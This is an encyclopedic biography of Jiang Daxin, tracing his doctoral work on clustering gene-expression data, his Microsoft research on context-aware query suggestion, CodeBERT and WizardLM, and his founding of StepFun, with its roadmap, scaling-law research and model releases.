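# Jiang Daxin, from Microsoft search research to chief executive of StepFun

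## Who Jiang Daxin is, and his training in data mining

Jiang Daxin (姜大昕) is a Chinese computer scientist and the chief executive of StepFun (阶跃星辰), a Shanghai company that builds large AI models. He founded it in April 2023, after about sixteen years at Microsoft, where he became a corporate vice president. He is known mostly for StepFun, which the Chinese press counts among the "six AI tigers" (AI六小虎), a group of model start-ups that includes Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. Since January 2026 he has led the company with its chairman, Yin Qi, a co-founder of the computer-vision firm Megvii. According to 虎嗅's *阶跃星辰* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Jiang still runs research and daily operations, while Yin handles strategy, capital and the push into consumer devices. StepFun had been preparing to list in Hong Kong, but 鉅亨網's *#階躍星辰 新聞*, the StepFun page of a Taiwanese financial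 news site, relayed a Reuters report of 4 December 2026 that the company had paused the plan.

In a talk for HKUST's *Data Science and Analytics Webinar Series 2021* (2021), the computer scientist Hang Li defined a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words, which means it gives each sentence a number for how likely that sentence is. A program that can do this can also produce text by picking a likely next word, then the one after that. A large language model does this with a neural network trained on a very large amount of text. The network's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which are set during training, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. StepFun makes both large language models and multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text.

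Jiang was chief scientist of Microsoft's Software Technology Center Asia (STCA, 微软亚洲互联网工程院), which press accounts of his Microsoft years often confuse with Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA), a research laboratory in Beijing. STCA is a product engineering organisation whose staff write language technology for products such as Bing, Teams and Outlook. *Language Scaling* (Shou, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a conference tutorial that Jiang helped to teach, lists his STCA title in its presenters' biographies.

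This confusion appears in Tech Buzz China's *JIANG Daxin (姜大昕)* (2026), whose summary line, "Ex-MSRA 16 years, rose to Chief Scientist", implies that he spent his whole Microsoft career in the laboratory. The same profile later places the chief scientist post at STCA, though it expands the initials as "Search Technology Center Asia". *Daxin Jiang*, a biography in the executive-education directory Coursalytics, reads as if Jiang wrote it. It dates his time at MSRA from 2007 to 2011, which would be roughly a quarter of his Microsoft career.

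### His degrees

Jiang has a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Science and Technology of China, according to his two surviving author biographies. These are the best evidence for his early education, and they appear at the end of the journal papers *An Interactive Approach to Mining Gene Expression Data* (Jiang, Pei and Zhang, October 2005) and *Mining gene–sample–time microarray data* (Jiang, Pei and colleagues, 2006). Neither gives the year of the degree.

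It is less clear whether he has a master's degree. Both biographies list him as a master's student at the Software Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences from 1998 to 2000, but neither mentions him receiving the degree. In the 2006 paper, the biographies of his co-authors Jian Pei, Chuan Lin and Chun Tang state that each "received" a master's. This suggests that Jiang left without finishing, rather than that his biography was loosely worded, but nothing confirms it. The agreement between his two biographies is also weak corroboration, since authors normally supply these texts themselves and the wording is nearly identical.

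His doctorate is better documented. The entry *Daxin Jiang* in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public database of doctorates and their supervisors, lists a PhD from the State University of New York at Buffalo in 2005, with the thesis "Mining Coherent Patterns and Clusters from Genomic Data". The 2006 biography gives the same university and year. His advisers were Aidong Zhang, a professor at Buffalo, and Jian Pei, who taught there from 2002 to 2004 before moving to Simon Fraser University in Canada. Pei continued to work with Jiang. He co-presented the 2021 tutorial, and the computer-science bibliography dblp, under *Daxin Jiang*, lists joint papers as late as 2023.

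### What he worked on: patterns in tables of genes

Data mining is the use of algorithms to find regular patterns in large collections of data. Jiang's data came from microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at the same time. In *Interactive Exploration of Coherent Patterns in Time-series Gene Expression Data*, Jiang, Pei and Zhang (2003) described the result as a table in which each row is a gene, each column is an experimental condition, and each cell holds the gene's expression level, or how active it is, under that condition. A column may stand for a patient, a tissue sample or a moment in time.

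A table with thousands of rows is too large to read by eye, so researchers cluster it. A clustering algorithm sorts objects into groups whose members resemble one another and differ from the members of other groups, without being given the correct groups beforehand. By the early 2000s, researchers had many such algorithms for gene data. Jiang, Tang and Zhang surveyed them in *Cluster analysis for gene expression data* (2004), published in a leading data-engineering journal, and divided them into three categories according to what they group.

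Clustering genes means comparing their rows of measurements. Genes whose activity rises and falls together may have similar functions or be controlled by the same mechanism, so researchers can form a hypothesis about a poorly understood gene from the others in its cluster. One standard test case has 517 human genes measured at twelve points in time, which biologists had already divided into ten groups.

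Clustering samples means comparing columns. If each column is a patient, the groups may match the sick and the healthy, or people who respond to a drug and people who do not. But a column contains thousands of genes, of which perhaps a few hundred matter to the process under study, and the rest can obscure their pattern.

Subspace clustering selects some of the rows and some of the columns together. A cellular process may be active in only a few samples, and one gene may take part in several processes, so two genes can be closely related under some conditions and unrelated under others. Comparing the genes across their whole rows would miss this.

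All of these methods need a measure of resemblance, and the choice of measure can reverse the answer. Take three invented genes under four conditions:

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gene B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Gene C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The obvious measure is straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two rows. A and B differ by 9, 18, 27 and 36, so the distance between them is √2430, or about 49.3. Ignoring signs, A and C differ by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the distance is √20, or about 4.5, and A belongs with C by this measure.

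Pearson's correlation coefficient instead measures whether two rows move together. The calculation first subtracts each row's average from its values, so A becomes −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and B becomes −15, −5, 5, 15. It then multiplies the two rows cell by cell and adds the products, which gives 50. Finally, it divides that sum by the square root of the product of the rows' summed squares, √(5 × 500), which is also 50. The correlation is +1, the highest possible value. For A and C, the same steps give −5 divided by 5, or −1, the lowest possible value, so A now belongs with B, and C is A's exact opposite.

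Biologists usually want the second answer. B is ten times as active as A, but both rise steadily across the four conditions, as one would expect if the same mechanism switched them on. C falls as A rises. Jiang and colleagues said they used correlation in their 2005 paper because analysts care more about the overall shape of a gene's profile than its absolute magnitude, and Euclidean distance works badly for profiles that differ by a shift or a scaling. They also rescaled every row to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the two measures always agree on which pair is closer. In the example, A and B become identical after rescaling, and A and C end up 4 apart.

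Correlation can mislead because it ignores the size of a change. A gene with readings of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 also correlates perfectly with A, though a change that small may be only measurement noise.

Suppose a fourth gene, D, has readings of 2, 4, 6 and 1. Its correlation with A is +1 over the first three conditions but about −0.06 over all four. An algorithm that compares only whole rows would therefore miss the connection between them in the subspace formed by the first three conditions.

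### Two pieces of the doctoral research

The survey mapped other people's methods. Jiang's own papers from the Buffalo years went after two particular troubles with them.

One problem was that gene data rarely falls into neat clusters. There tend to be "intermediate" genes between any two groups, and a chain of genes, each quite similar to the last, often connects two completely different profiles. In a yeast study that Jiang and his advisers cited, researchers had placed 416 of 6,220 measured gene transcripts in five clusters and treated the other 5,804 as noise around them. Even within the five clusters, 22 transcripts belonged to more than one phase of the cell cycle. An algorithm that must put every gene in exactly one cluster will draw the borders between such groups more or less arbitrarily.

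Jiang and colleagues' method leaves drawing borders around groups of genes until the end. Their program measures how densely other genes cluster around each gene and stores the result in what they called an attraction tree. From the tree it computes an index that helps a biologist see where a shared pattern probably lies. The biologist picks out the patterns, splits the interesting ones further if needed, and only then decides how close a gene must be to a pattern to belong to it. A gene may belong to several patterns. Jiang and colleagues reported that the method found most of the patterns in their test data, with higher accuracy than the leading alternatives. However, they were testing their own tool, and a method that relies on a user's judgement is hard to compare fairly with one that runs unattended.

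The other problem was a new kind of data with three dimensions instead of two: genes, samples and time. The motivating example in Jiang and colleagues' 2006 paper was a set of 13 multiple sclerosis patients whose gene activity was measured at ten points in time. The standard treatment, interferon beta, worked well in only 30–40% of patients, and doctors had no validated marker to track its long-term effect. If some patients shared a distinctive response in some genes, an algorithm might identify those patients and genes.

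Under their definition, a gene is "coherent" across a group of patients if its time profiles in any two of those patients correlate at or above a threshold δ, which the user sets. A coherent gene cluster is a set of genes and a set of patients such that every gene is coherent across all of those patients. The cluster must be as large as possible, and must meet a minimum size to exclude chance matches. Genes in the same cluster need not resemble each other, as long as each behaves consistently from patient to patient.

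Checking every combination of genes and samples is infeasible, since 1,000 genes and 20 samples give about 10³⁰⁷ of them. The algorithms shorten the search by using the fact that any part of a coherent cluster is itself coherent, so when a combination fails, they can skip every larger combination that contains it. For each gene, a preparatory step treats the samples as points, links two points when the gene's profiles in them correlate strongly enough, and looks for the largest sets in which every point is linked to every other. This problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast in all cases. Jiang and his co-authors relied on real data sets of this kind being sparse and typically having fewer than 100 samples, which was reasonable at the time.

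They tested the algorithms on the real patient data and on synthetic data, and offered the clusters as hypotheses for biologists to follow up, so the result is a computing one, not a medical one. The conference version was runner-up for the best application paper award at SIGKDD 2004, a major data-mining conference. The award is one of the better-supported items in Jiang's early record, because it appears both in his later biographies and on a slide in *Extension of our work by other groups*, from the National University of Singapore.

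### The Nanyang post

After his doctorate, Jiang became an assistant professor of computer engineering at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The first page of the 2006 paper gives his Nanyang address and university e-mail account, and the biography at the end describes the post as his current one. A 2006 committee list for PAKDD, the Pacific-Asia data-mining conference, also gives Nanyang as the affiliation of "Jiang Daxin", and the list has no obvious link to his own biographies.

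The dates of his time at Nanyang are less certain, because only the Coursalytics biography gives them, as 2005–2006. They are consistent with the other evidence. The October 2005 paper, last revised that March, lists him as a doctoral candidate at Buffalo, and by 2007 he was at Microsoft Research Asia. But no appointment record confirms the start or the end, and the printed evidence also allows for his having stayed at Nanyang into early 2007. Either way, he was there only briefly. The 2006 biography already lists information retrieval, the discipline behind search engines, among his research interests, alongside the bioinformatics he was about to leave.

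## Search and language research at Microsoft, 2007 to 2023

Jiang joined Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) in March 2007 at a junior grade. Sixteen years later he was leading more than 400 scientists and engineers who worked mainly on the Bing search engine. Pandaily, an English-language site about Chinese technology, published the fullest account with dates of the years between in its 2023 article *Microsoft Global Partner Jiang Daxin Starts A Large-scale Modeling Business*. The article drew partly on his LinkedIn page.

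| From | Where | Post |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | MSRA | Associate researcher, then researcher |
| 2011 | STCA | Transfer to product engineering |
| About 2017 | STCA | Partner (a senior Microsoft grade), deputy head and chief scientist |
| March 2023 | STCA | Vice president, and general manager of the web experience, search and distribution group |

Tech Buzz China instead says he joined in 2007 as a principal researcher, while the Coursalytics biography calls him a lead researcher. Coursalytics and Pandaily could both be right if "lead researcher" was the highest grade he reached at the laboratory. Principal researcher would have been a very senior starting grade for someone two years past his doctorate.

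Pandaily's first sentence calls Jiang chief scientist of MSRA, but the article later places the post at STCA, as the Coursalytics biography does. STCA is almost certainly right. In a 2020 paper on the CodeBERT model, Jiang and two colleagues gave their employer as "Microsoft Search Technology Center Asia", while other co-authors gave MSRA. Tech Buzz China's expansion of the initials was therefore a real name for the organisation. Microsoft's *Leadership team* page lists a different head for each body, and its *Qi Zhang* page places the web experience team under Zhang, STCA's senior deputy head. Pandaily also says Jiang rose to "chief scientist" within MSRA before 2011, which may be a mistranslation of the Chinese for lead researcher.

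Jiang's final rank at Microsoft is uncertain. English-language profiles often call him a corporate vice president, but Pandaily quotes his LinkedIn page as reading "Vice President". Microsoft's Chinese leadership page translates "corporate vice president" as 全球资深副总裁, literally "global senior vice president", whereas 虎嗅 calls Jiang 全球副总裁, without the word for "senior". Microsoft's English page lists Gebi Liang, a deputy head of STCA, as a plain "vice president", so the title does exist there. This suggests that Jiang became a vice president, rather than a corporate vice president, in March 2023. He founded StepFun the following month.

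Two sources give different sizes for Jiang's team, probably because the figures come from different years. The Coursalytics biography describes a group of about 200 that supplied language technology to Bing, Microsoft 365 and Cognitive Services, Microsoft's AI tools for outside developers. Pandaily's article puts the team at over 400 by 2023 and adds Office and Xbox to the products it served. The biography is presumably older, since it credits him with 60-odd papers and the article with more than 100.

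The IEEE Computer Society, part of the engineering association IEEE, lists Jiang as a Fellow in the class of 2025 for contributions to context-aware search and "language scaling", which means extending language software from one language to many at low cost. Tech Buzz China mistakenly gives the year as 2024, probably because IEEE chooses each class the year before. According to the Chinese technology news site ijiwei, about 300 people a year have received the fellowship over the past decade, and IEEE caps the number at 0.1% of its members. IEEE gave Jiang the honour after he had founded StepFun, but for work from his Microsoft years.

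### Suggesting the next search

At MSRA Jiang moved from gene data to search logs, where clustering was also useful. A search log records what each anonymous user typed, when, and which results they clicked. Queries average two or three words, and many are ambiguous. Someone who types "gladiator" may want Roman history or the film. If the same person has just searched for "beautiful mind", the film is the better guess, because Russell Crowe stars in both films.

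Search engines already suggested queries, mostly by finding ones that were similar to the current query or often appeared beside it. *Context-aware query suggestion by mining click-through and session data* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) presented a method that also used the preceding queries. *Mining Concept Sequences from Large-Scale Search Logs for Context-Aware Query Suggestion* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) extended the method and described it in more detail.

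Their program first groups queries that mean roughly the same thing, based on which web addresses people clicked after typing them. It treats each address's share of a query's clicks as a coordinate, then rescales the query's coordinates so that their squares add up to 1. For example, if 80% of the clicks for "queen band" go to the group's own site and 20% to an encyclopedia article, the query's coordinates are (0.97, 0.24). If the clicks for "queen group" split 60% to 40% between the same two pages, its coordinates are (0.83, 0.55), and the straight-line distance between the two queries is 0.34. If the clicks for "queen elizabeth" all go to other addresses, it is √2, or about 1.41, from both, the greatest distance possible.

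Real logs have fewer links than this. In Liao and colleagues' data, the average query led to only 1.57 addresses, so many queries with the same meaning had no address in common. They let the weights spread one step further, from a query to its addresses, to other queries that led to those addresses, and then to those queries' addresses. This raised the average to 3.1 addresses per query. They stopped after one extra step because further steps began to connect unrelated queries.

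The data contained 28.3 million distinct queries, far too many to compare every pair, so the program reads through the list once. It adds each query to the nearest existing cluster if the cluster stays compact enough, and otherwise starts a new one. Queries that share no address are at the maximum distance from each other, so the program checks only clusters that have an address in common with the new query, on average at most about eight. Liao and colleagues called each finished cluster a concept.

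The program then takes each session, a run of searches by one person, and replaces every query with its concept, so people who used different words for the same thing produce the same sequence. It counts which concepts tend to follow each common sequence and stores the results in a suffix tree, an index that can match a sequence from its most recent item backwards. All of this happens in advance, so when someone is searching, the program only has to convert their recent queries into concepts, find the longest stored sequence that matches, and suggest popular queries from the concepts that usually came next.

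In an invented example, a user types "queen group" and then "mercury". The log has 1,000 sessions that continued after "mercury", of which 600 went on to the planet, 300 to the metal and 100 to the singer. A program that considers only "mercury" would suggest something about the planet. But in 50 of those sessions the user had searched for the band just before, and 45 of the 50 went on to the singer, so a program that also considers the previous search suggests "freddie mercury". Only two of the 50 users might have typed the exact words "queen group", too few to learn from, but the program can still use the other 48 sessions because it has put "queen group" and "queen band" in the same concept.

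Cao and colleagues tested the method on a log of 1.8 billion queries, 2.6 billion clicks and 840 million sessions from a commercial search engine, which their abstract does not name. They reported that it offered suggestions more often than two existing methods, and that its suggestions were better. Liao and colleagues got the same result against three methods on a log of 4.0 billion queries and 1.87 billion sessions, which they described as far larger than any in earlier work. Both tests used past searches, so they don't show how much the suggestions would have helped people using a live search engine.

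Pandaily and the Coursalytics biography both credit Jiang with the best application paper award at SIGKDD 2008, where Cao and colleagues presented this work. Neither names the winning paper, but it was very probably this one.

Jiang was the second of seven authors on the 2008 paper and the second of six on the 2011 paper, and both first authors were from Chinese universities. A patent application for the technique, *Context-Aware Query Suggestion By Mining Log Data* (Jiang and Li, 2010), is better evidence of his own contribution. It lists only two inventors, Jiang and his MSRA colleague Hang Li. Under US law, an inventor must have helped to conceive the invention, which is a stricter test than authorship of a paper.

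Microsoft owned the application, and USPTO.report lists the granted patent as *Context-aware query suggestion by mining log data*. The patent shows that Microsoft thought the idea worth protecting, but not that Bing ever used it. Liao and colleagues mentioned that Bing offered query suggestions by 2011, but did not say that Bing used their method.

### CodeBERT

By the time Jiang was chief scientist at STCA, language researchers had largely switched to pre-training. They trained a neural network on a lot of raw text, usually by having it fill in missing words, and then adapted it to a specific task with a much smaller set of examples. Google's BERT (2018) made the approach popular, and RoBERTa (2019) was an improved version of BERT. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to computer programs.

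CodeBERT has 125 million parameters and the same design as the smaller version of RoBERTa. Its training data came from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, in six programming languages: Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. The data contained about 2.1 million functions (short units of code), each paired with a programmer's description, and another 6.4 million without descriptions.

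Feng and colleagues trained the model on two exercises. In the first, they hid 15% of the words and code symbols in each pair of description and code, and the model had to restore them. It could use either half of the pair to fill gaps in the other. In the second, small helper programs filled the gaps with plausible substitutes, and the model had to classify each item as original or replaced. The helper programs could be trained on code without descriptions, so the extra 6.4 million functions could be used too.

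The main results compare CodeBERT with RoBERTa, and with a copy of RoBERTa that the team had trained further on code alone:

| Test | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with code | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding code from a description (maximum 1) | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.760 |
| Writing a description of code (maximum 100) | 16.57 | 17.35 | 17.83 |
| Choosing "max" or "min" for a gap in code | 62.5% | 74.1% | 85.7% |
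| The same, without the code after the gap | 52.2% | 56.7% | 59.1% |

In the search test, the model had to pick the right function from among 999 wrong ones. It scored 1 for ranking the right function first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, and the table gives the average. The description scores measure overlap with the programmer's wording. For the two gap tests, the team used a version of CodeBERT trained only to restore hidden words, without further training for the task.

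The gain in code search is solid, but little of it came from the more novel exercise, because a version trained without the substitutes had already reached 0.755. Learning from code and descriptions together mattered more, as did starting from RoBERTa's parameters. A version that began from scratch scored only 0.700. The last row also shows that the model did little better than chance when it had only the code before the gap, as when a programmer is still typing. On C#, a language absent from its training data, it scored 22.36 for descriptions, behind the 23.04 of an older system that analysed the structure of the code.

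Jiang was the tenth of eleven authors. The two lead authors were university students interning at MSRA, and the corresponding author was at the Harbin Institute of Technology. Jiang's organisation took part in the collaboration, but nothing in the paper indicates that he led it.

### A manager's publication record

Jiang's name comes near the end of the author list on CodeBERT, as is typical of his later Microsoft papers. dblp lists 26 conference papers by him for 2023, and he is the last author on 19 of them and the first on none. In computer science the last place usually goes to the senior person who ran the group or supervised the work. His placement is fair evidence that he was directing a large research programme, but weak evidence that any particular idea was his.

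dblp lists 138 conference papers and 12 journal articles by Jiang through the end of 2023, including his early work on genes and data mining. 虎嗅 reports that he published nearly 200 papers on language processing while at Microsoft. That count would probably have to include preprints, many of which are earlier versions of the same papers.

About half of the 2023 conference papers concern retrieval, or finding documents that answer a query, which is the central job of a search engine. Binxing Jiao, who led Bing's core search team according to 虎嗅, co-authored several. Another paper, on recommendation, used logs from Microsoft's Edge browser. So Jiang's researchers were working with the people who built Bing and had data from Microsoft products. According to Pandaily, his team's main job was developing Bing's algorithms and infrastructure, and 虎嗅 adds that he worked on the voice assistant Cortana.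 This is good evidence that he was responsible for work on Bing, but tracing any one published method into the search engine is much harder, and none of these sources does so.

### WizardLM

The best-known paper from the end of this period is *WizardLM*, which Can Xu, Qingfeng Sun and six colleagues, with Jiang listed last, posted in April 2023. It dealt with a practical problem at the time in training language models to follow instructions. After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. Writing these examples by hand is slow and expensive, and people tend to write easy ones.

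Xu and colleagues had a language model write them instead, using a method they called Evol-Instruct. They began with 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, a Stanford project that had itself generated them by machine from 175 human-written examples. For each instruction, their program picked one of six operations at random and asked ChatGPT to carry it out. Five of these make an instruction harder:

- adding a constraint
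- asking about the subject in more depth
- replacing general terms with specific ones
- requiring more steps of reasoning
- adding material such as a table or a piece of code

The sixth produces a completely new instruction in the same field, on a rarer topic. A harder version of "Suggest a pet" might be "Suggest a pet for a small flat", and a round later "Suggest two pets for a small flat and compare what they cost per year". The researchers asked for a version only "a bit harder" each time, with at most 10 to 20 extra words, because they feared that a set full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model worse at ordinary ones.

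ChatGPT then answered each new instruction. The program rejected a rewrite if ChatGPT judged it equivalent to the original, or if it contained phrases left over from the prompt, such as "rewritten prompt". It also rejected a rewrite if the answer was under 80 words and contained "sorry", or consisted only of punctuation and filler words. After a rejection, the original instruction went back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. These crude filters did not check whether an answer was correct, so a confident mistake would pass into the training data.

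Four rounds produced 250,000 instructions. The team used 70,000 of them to train a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's openly available model, matching the number of conversations used to train Vicuna. Other researchers had built Vicuna from LLaMA using conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and shared online. Because ChatGPT had supplied the answers in both cases, the comparison was mostly between machine-written and human-written instructions.

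Ten annotators compared the models' responses without knowing which model had written each one. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the team's own test of 218 instructions, and 3.8 points higher on a smaller test by Vicuna's developers. Against ChatGPT, WizardLM won 28.0% of comparisons and lost 40.8%, but on the hardest instructions it won 42.9% and lost 35.0%.

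That last result appears in the paper's abstract, but it is the least reliable because it rests on only part of a small test that the researchers built themselves. When they had GPT-4 grade the responses instead, ChatGPT came out ahead on the hard instructions too, with WizardLM at about 88% of its score. Xu and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to people's preference for tidy formatting. GPT-4 also scored WizardLM clearly lower in code, mathematics and reasoning, and at 78% of ChatGPT's level overall. The evidence better supports the more modest finding that, for a small model, 70,000 machine-written instructions worked at least as well as the same number of real conversations.

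By 2025 and 2026, developers routinely trained large models on machine-written data, and they often checked it by running the code or verifying the final answer rather than only searching for the word "sorry".

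## Leaving Microsoft and founding StepFun on a technical plan

StepFun was registered in Shanghai on 6 April 2023, only weeks after Jiang's last promotion at Microsoft. The usual explanation for his quick exit is a story, repeated by 虎嗅, that early that year he gave Microsoft a ten-page technical document urging it to develop its own large model. In this account, Microsoft turned him down and kept backing OpenAI, so he decided to build one himself.

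The evidence for this is thin. 虎嗅 published it in November 2026, more than three years after the event, and described it as often quoted in the media. 虎嗅 does not say who first reported it or who at Microsoft received the document, and does not quote Jiang about it. Pandaily covered his departure in some detail at the time but did not mention a document.

The story is plausible, since Microsoft had expanded its investment in OpenAI that January and had little reason to pay for a competitor. But it is too simple, because Microsoft had already trained a 17-billion-parameter language model in 2020 and, with Nvidia, a 530-billion-parameter one in 2021. If the document exists, Jiang was presumably proposing a rival to OpenAI's GPT models rather than Microsoft's first large model. For now, the story is best treated as an unconfirmed press account.

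### The people and the name

Pandaily had heard that two former Microsoft Research Asia colleagues were supporting Jiang, one of them the young chief executive of a well-known AI company. That description fits Yin Qi, who, according to 虎嗅, helped plan StepFun's strategy and hiring from the start.

Three people led the technical work under Jiang. Zhu Yibo was in charge of the systems for training a model on thousands of chips at once, and had already built several clusters of more than 10,000 chips. Jiao Binxing, Jiang's co-author from Bing, was in charge of data. Zhang Xiangyu came from Megvii to lead the work on algorithms. He co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced ResNet, an image recognition design that lets each layer of a network pass its input straight on to later layers, which made it practical to train networks with far more layers than before.

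Zhang Xiangyu's reputation helped with recruiting. An engineer who joined in December 2023 told 虎嗅 that he remembered the company for having chips and for having Zhang. The engineer had spent more than ten years at a large internet company, where chips were scattered across departments and getting a few thousand for one project could take months of negotiation. StepFun had built its own machine room by the time he joined, though its first employees had worked out of a WeWork.

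The company's Chinese name, 阶跃, comes from the step function, which outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. In the earliest neural networks, each artificial neuron added up its inputs and applied a step function to the total to determine whether it fired. The name also means a sudden jump, and StepFun has said it suggests faster-than-linear growth, in keeping with the industry's belief in scaling laws. This explanation is odd because scaling laws predict smooth improvement with diminishing returns.

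### The plan

According to 虎嗅, Jiang's roadmap has not changed since the company began. It has four steps:

1. Build models that each handle one kind of data, such as text.
2. Build multimodal models.
3. Combine understanding and generation in one model.
4. Build a world model.

*Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says startup founder* (2024), The Star's report on a talk Jiang gave in Shanghai, describes a world model as one that forms an internal representation of its surroundings from visual and other data. Such a model could predict, for instance, that a glass pushed off a table will fall and probably break.

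The third step is a single model that both describes pictures and draws them. A separate drawing program may produce a convincing glass without representing anything about how glasses behave. In *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments, Predicts Shift in C-End Traffic Investment*, a May 2025 interview on the technology site TMTPost, Jiang told Zhang (2025) that he wanted one model to do both so that what it generates makes sense in context. He also called the combination crucial for a world model, and therefore for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

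In early 2024 Jiang set out a second scheme, which describes how a model learns in three stages. In the first, the model imitates the world by learning to predict text, images and other existing records. In the second, it explores through reinforcement learning, in which it tries things, receives a reward when they work, and becomes more likely to repeat them. In the third, it induces new laws by finding regularities that nobody has given it.

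The second stage was a good prediction. OpenAI released o1, the model that made reinforcement learning for reasoning popular, in September 2024. But researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades, and Jiang was not alone in expecting it to matter for language models. The third stage is too loosely defined to test. For example, finding an unknown pattern in a table of genes, as the programs he wrote for his doctorate did, might count as inducing a law under a generous reading.

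His argument for multimodality has a similar gap. People learn about the physical world largely by seeing and handling it, so a system with the full range of human abilities would need to deal with images and space. That is a good reason to want multimodal AGI, but it does not show that a company should train on every kind of data from early on rather than get language right first and add the rest later.

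Jiang seems to have said little in public about AI safety, risk or regulation. When he said "We have no fear" about the road to AGI in the TMTPost interview, he was expressing confidence that StepFun could build the models, not commenting on whether they would be dangerous.

### Scaling and the shortage of chips

Jiang's other condition for AGI is scale. In his July 2024 talk he predicted that language models would eventually reach hundreds of trillions of parameters, hundreds of times the size of StepFun's largest. He cited the improvement from one GPT model to the next, which is real evidence, and the money that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were putting into computing centres, which mostly shows that those companies shared his belief. He also conceded that shortages of data and people, and doubts about the return on investment, might slow progress.

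The best-known scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, shows what the bet involves:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling both the parameters and the data takes about four times as much computing and lowers the error by 0.046. Quadrupling the computing again lowers it by only another 0.038. Under this formula, the error never falls below 1.69, no matter how large the model and its training data are.

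Jiang and Zhang Xiangyu were among the authors of *Farseer* (2025), a paper that tries to improve on this law. In the Chinchilla formula, parameters and data act separately. Doubling the data from 1.4 trillion tokens lowers the error by 0.029 whether the model has one billion parameters or 70 billion. The Farseer team lets the benefit of data depend on the size of the model:

L = U(N) + B(N) / D^A(N)

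U, B and A, previously fixed numbers, are now functions of model size N, each with the form exp(a·N^c + b) and its own three constants. A(N) controls how quickly extra data lowers the error, B(N) sets how much error data can remove, and U(N) is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

The new formula has nine adjustable constants where Chinchilla's has five, so it would fit past results better almost automatically. A fairer test is to fit both formulas to smaller training runs and use them to predict larger ones. The team trained about 1,000 models, using roughly three million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and reported that Farseer reduced the error of such predictions "by 433%". An error can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means Chinchilla's error was about five times as large.

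A better law lets a company short of chips compare two training methods on small models and predict which will work better at full size. But StepFun's study itself used about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's V3 model took to train. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models upset the industry in early 2025, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China.

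The main objection to Jiang's plan is that US export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, which also have less money than their American rivals. DeepSeek also showed how far a team could get by economising. Another of the "six tigers", 01.AI, stopped training models of a trillion parameters or more and turned to setting up DeepSeek's models for business customers.

StepFun has given only short answers about chips. At a press briefing in June 2024, Zhu said that demand for computing power would never end and that the export restrictions were "manageable", but he did not explain how (Chen, *Shanghai AI start-up founded by ex-Microsoft engineers bets on ‘scaling law’*). When Jiang discussed the lessons of DeepSeek with TMTPost a year later, he talked about its growth without advertising, not its sparing use of chips. He also said that StepFun would keep developing its own base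 models because AGI depended on them.

StepFun answered the objection more fully in the design of its models. It released Step 3 in July 2025 and formed an alliance with Huawei and other Chinese chip makers to get the model running well on their hardware. By the company's own measurement, Step 3 could produce up to 4,039 tokens per second per Nvidia chip, against 2,324 for DeepSeek-V3 in the same set-up. This result concerns the cost of running a model, not of training one, but it suggests that StepFun had accepted much of the objection.

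### What StepFun built

Jiang presented the first models in Shanghai on 23 March 2024: Step-1 for language, Step-1V for language and images, and a preview of Step-2, a much larger language model. The main language models and flagships since then have not grown steadily:

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-1 | March 2024 | about 100 billion | not given |
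| Step-2 | July 2024 (preview in March) | 1 trillion | not given |
| Step 3 | July 2025 | 321 billion | 38 billion |
| Step 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 196 billion | 11 billion |
| Step 3.7 Flash | May 2026 | nearly 200 billion | about 11 billion |
| Step 5 | December 2026 (preview in September) | 600 billion | 27 billion |

The last column is there because StepFun has used a design called mixture of experts since Step-2. An ordinary ("dense") neural network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Step 5 uses 27 billion of its 600 billion parameters at a time, or 4.5%, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 27 billion parameters. It still needs enough memory to hold all 600 billion, about 600 gigabytes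 at one byte per parameter.

Step-2 is the strongest evidence that StepFun was right to bet early on model size. In November 2024, when the company was nineteen months old, Step-2 ranked first among Chinese models and fifth in the world on LiveBench, according to 虎嗅. StepFun does not run LiveBench, whose organisers regularly replace the questions so that models cannot do well just by having seen the answers in training.

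After that the models shrank. Step 3 has about a third as many parameters as Step-2, and the Flash models have fewer still. Even Step 5 has only 60% as many as Step-2. The scaling laws also involve training data, so this does not refute them. A smaller model trained on much more text can beat a larger one, and may have used more computing power. But StepFun's releases since 2024 show no trend towards hundreds of trillions of parameters.

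The smaller models also did well in tests. NVIDIA's model description *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives the model a score of 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software faults. Li Hao (2026), in the DoNews column *为什么阶跃星辰获得了第二次机会*, reported that Step 3.7 Flash came first in several rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, including those for output speed and value for money.

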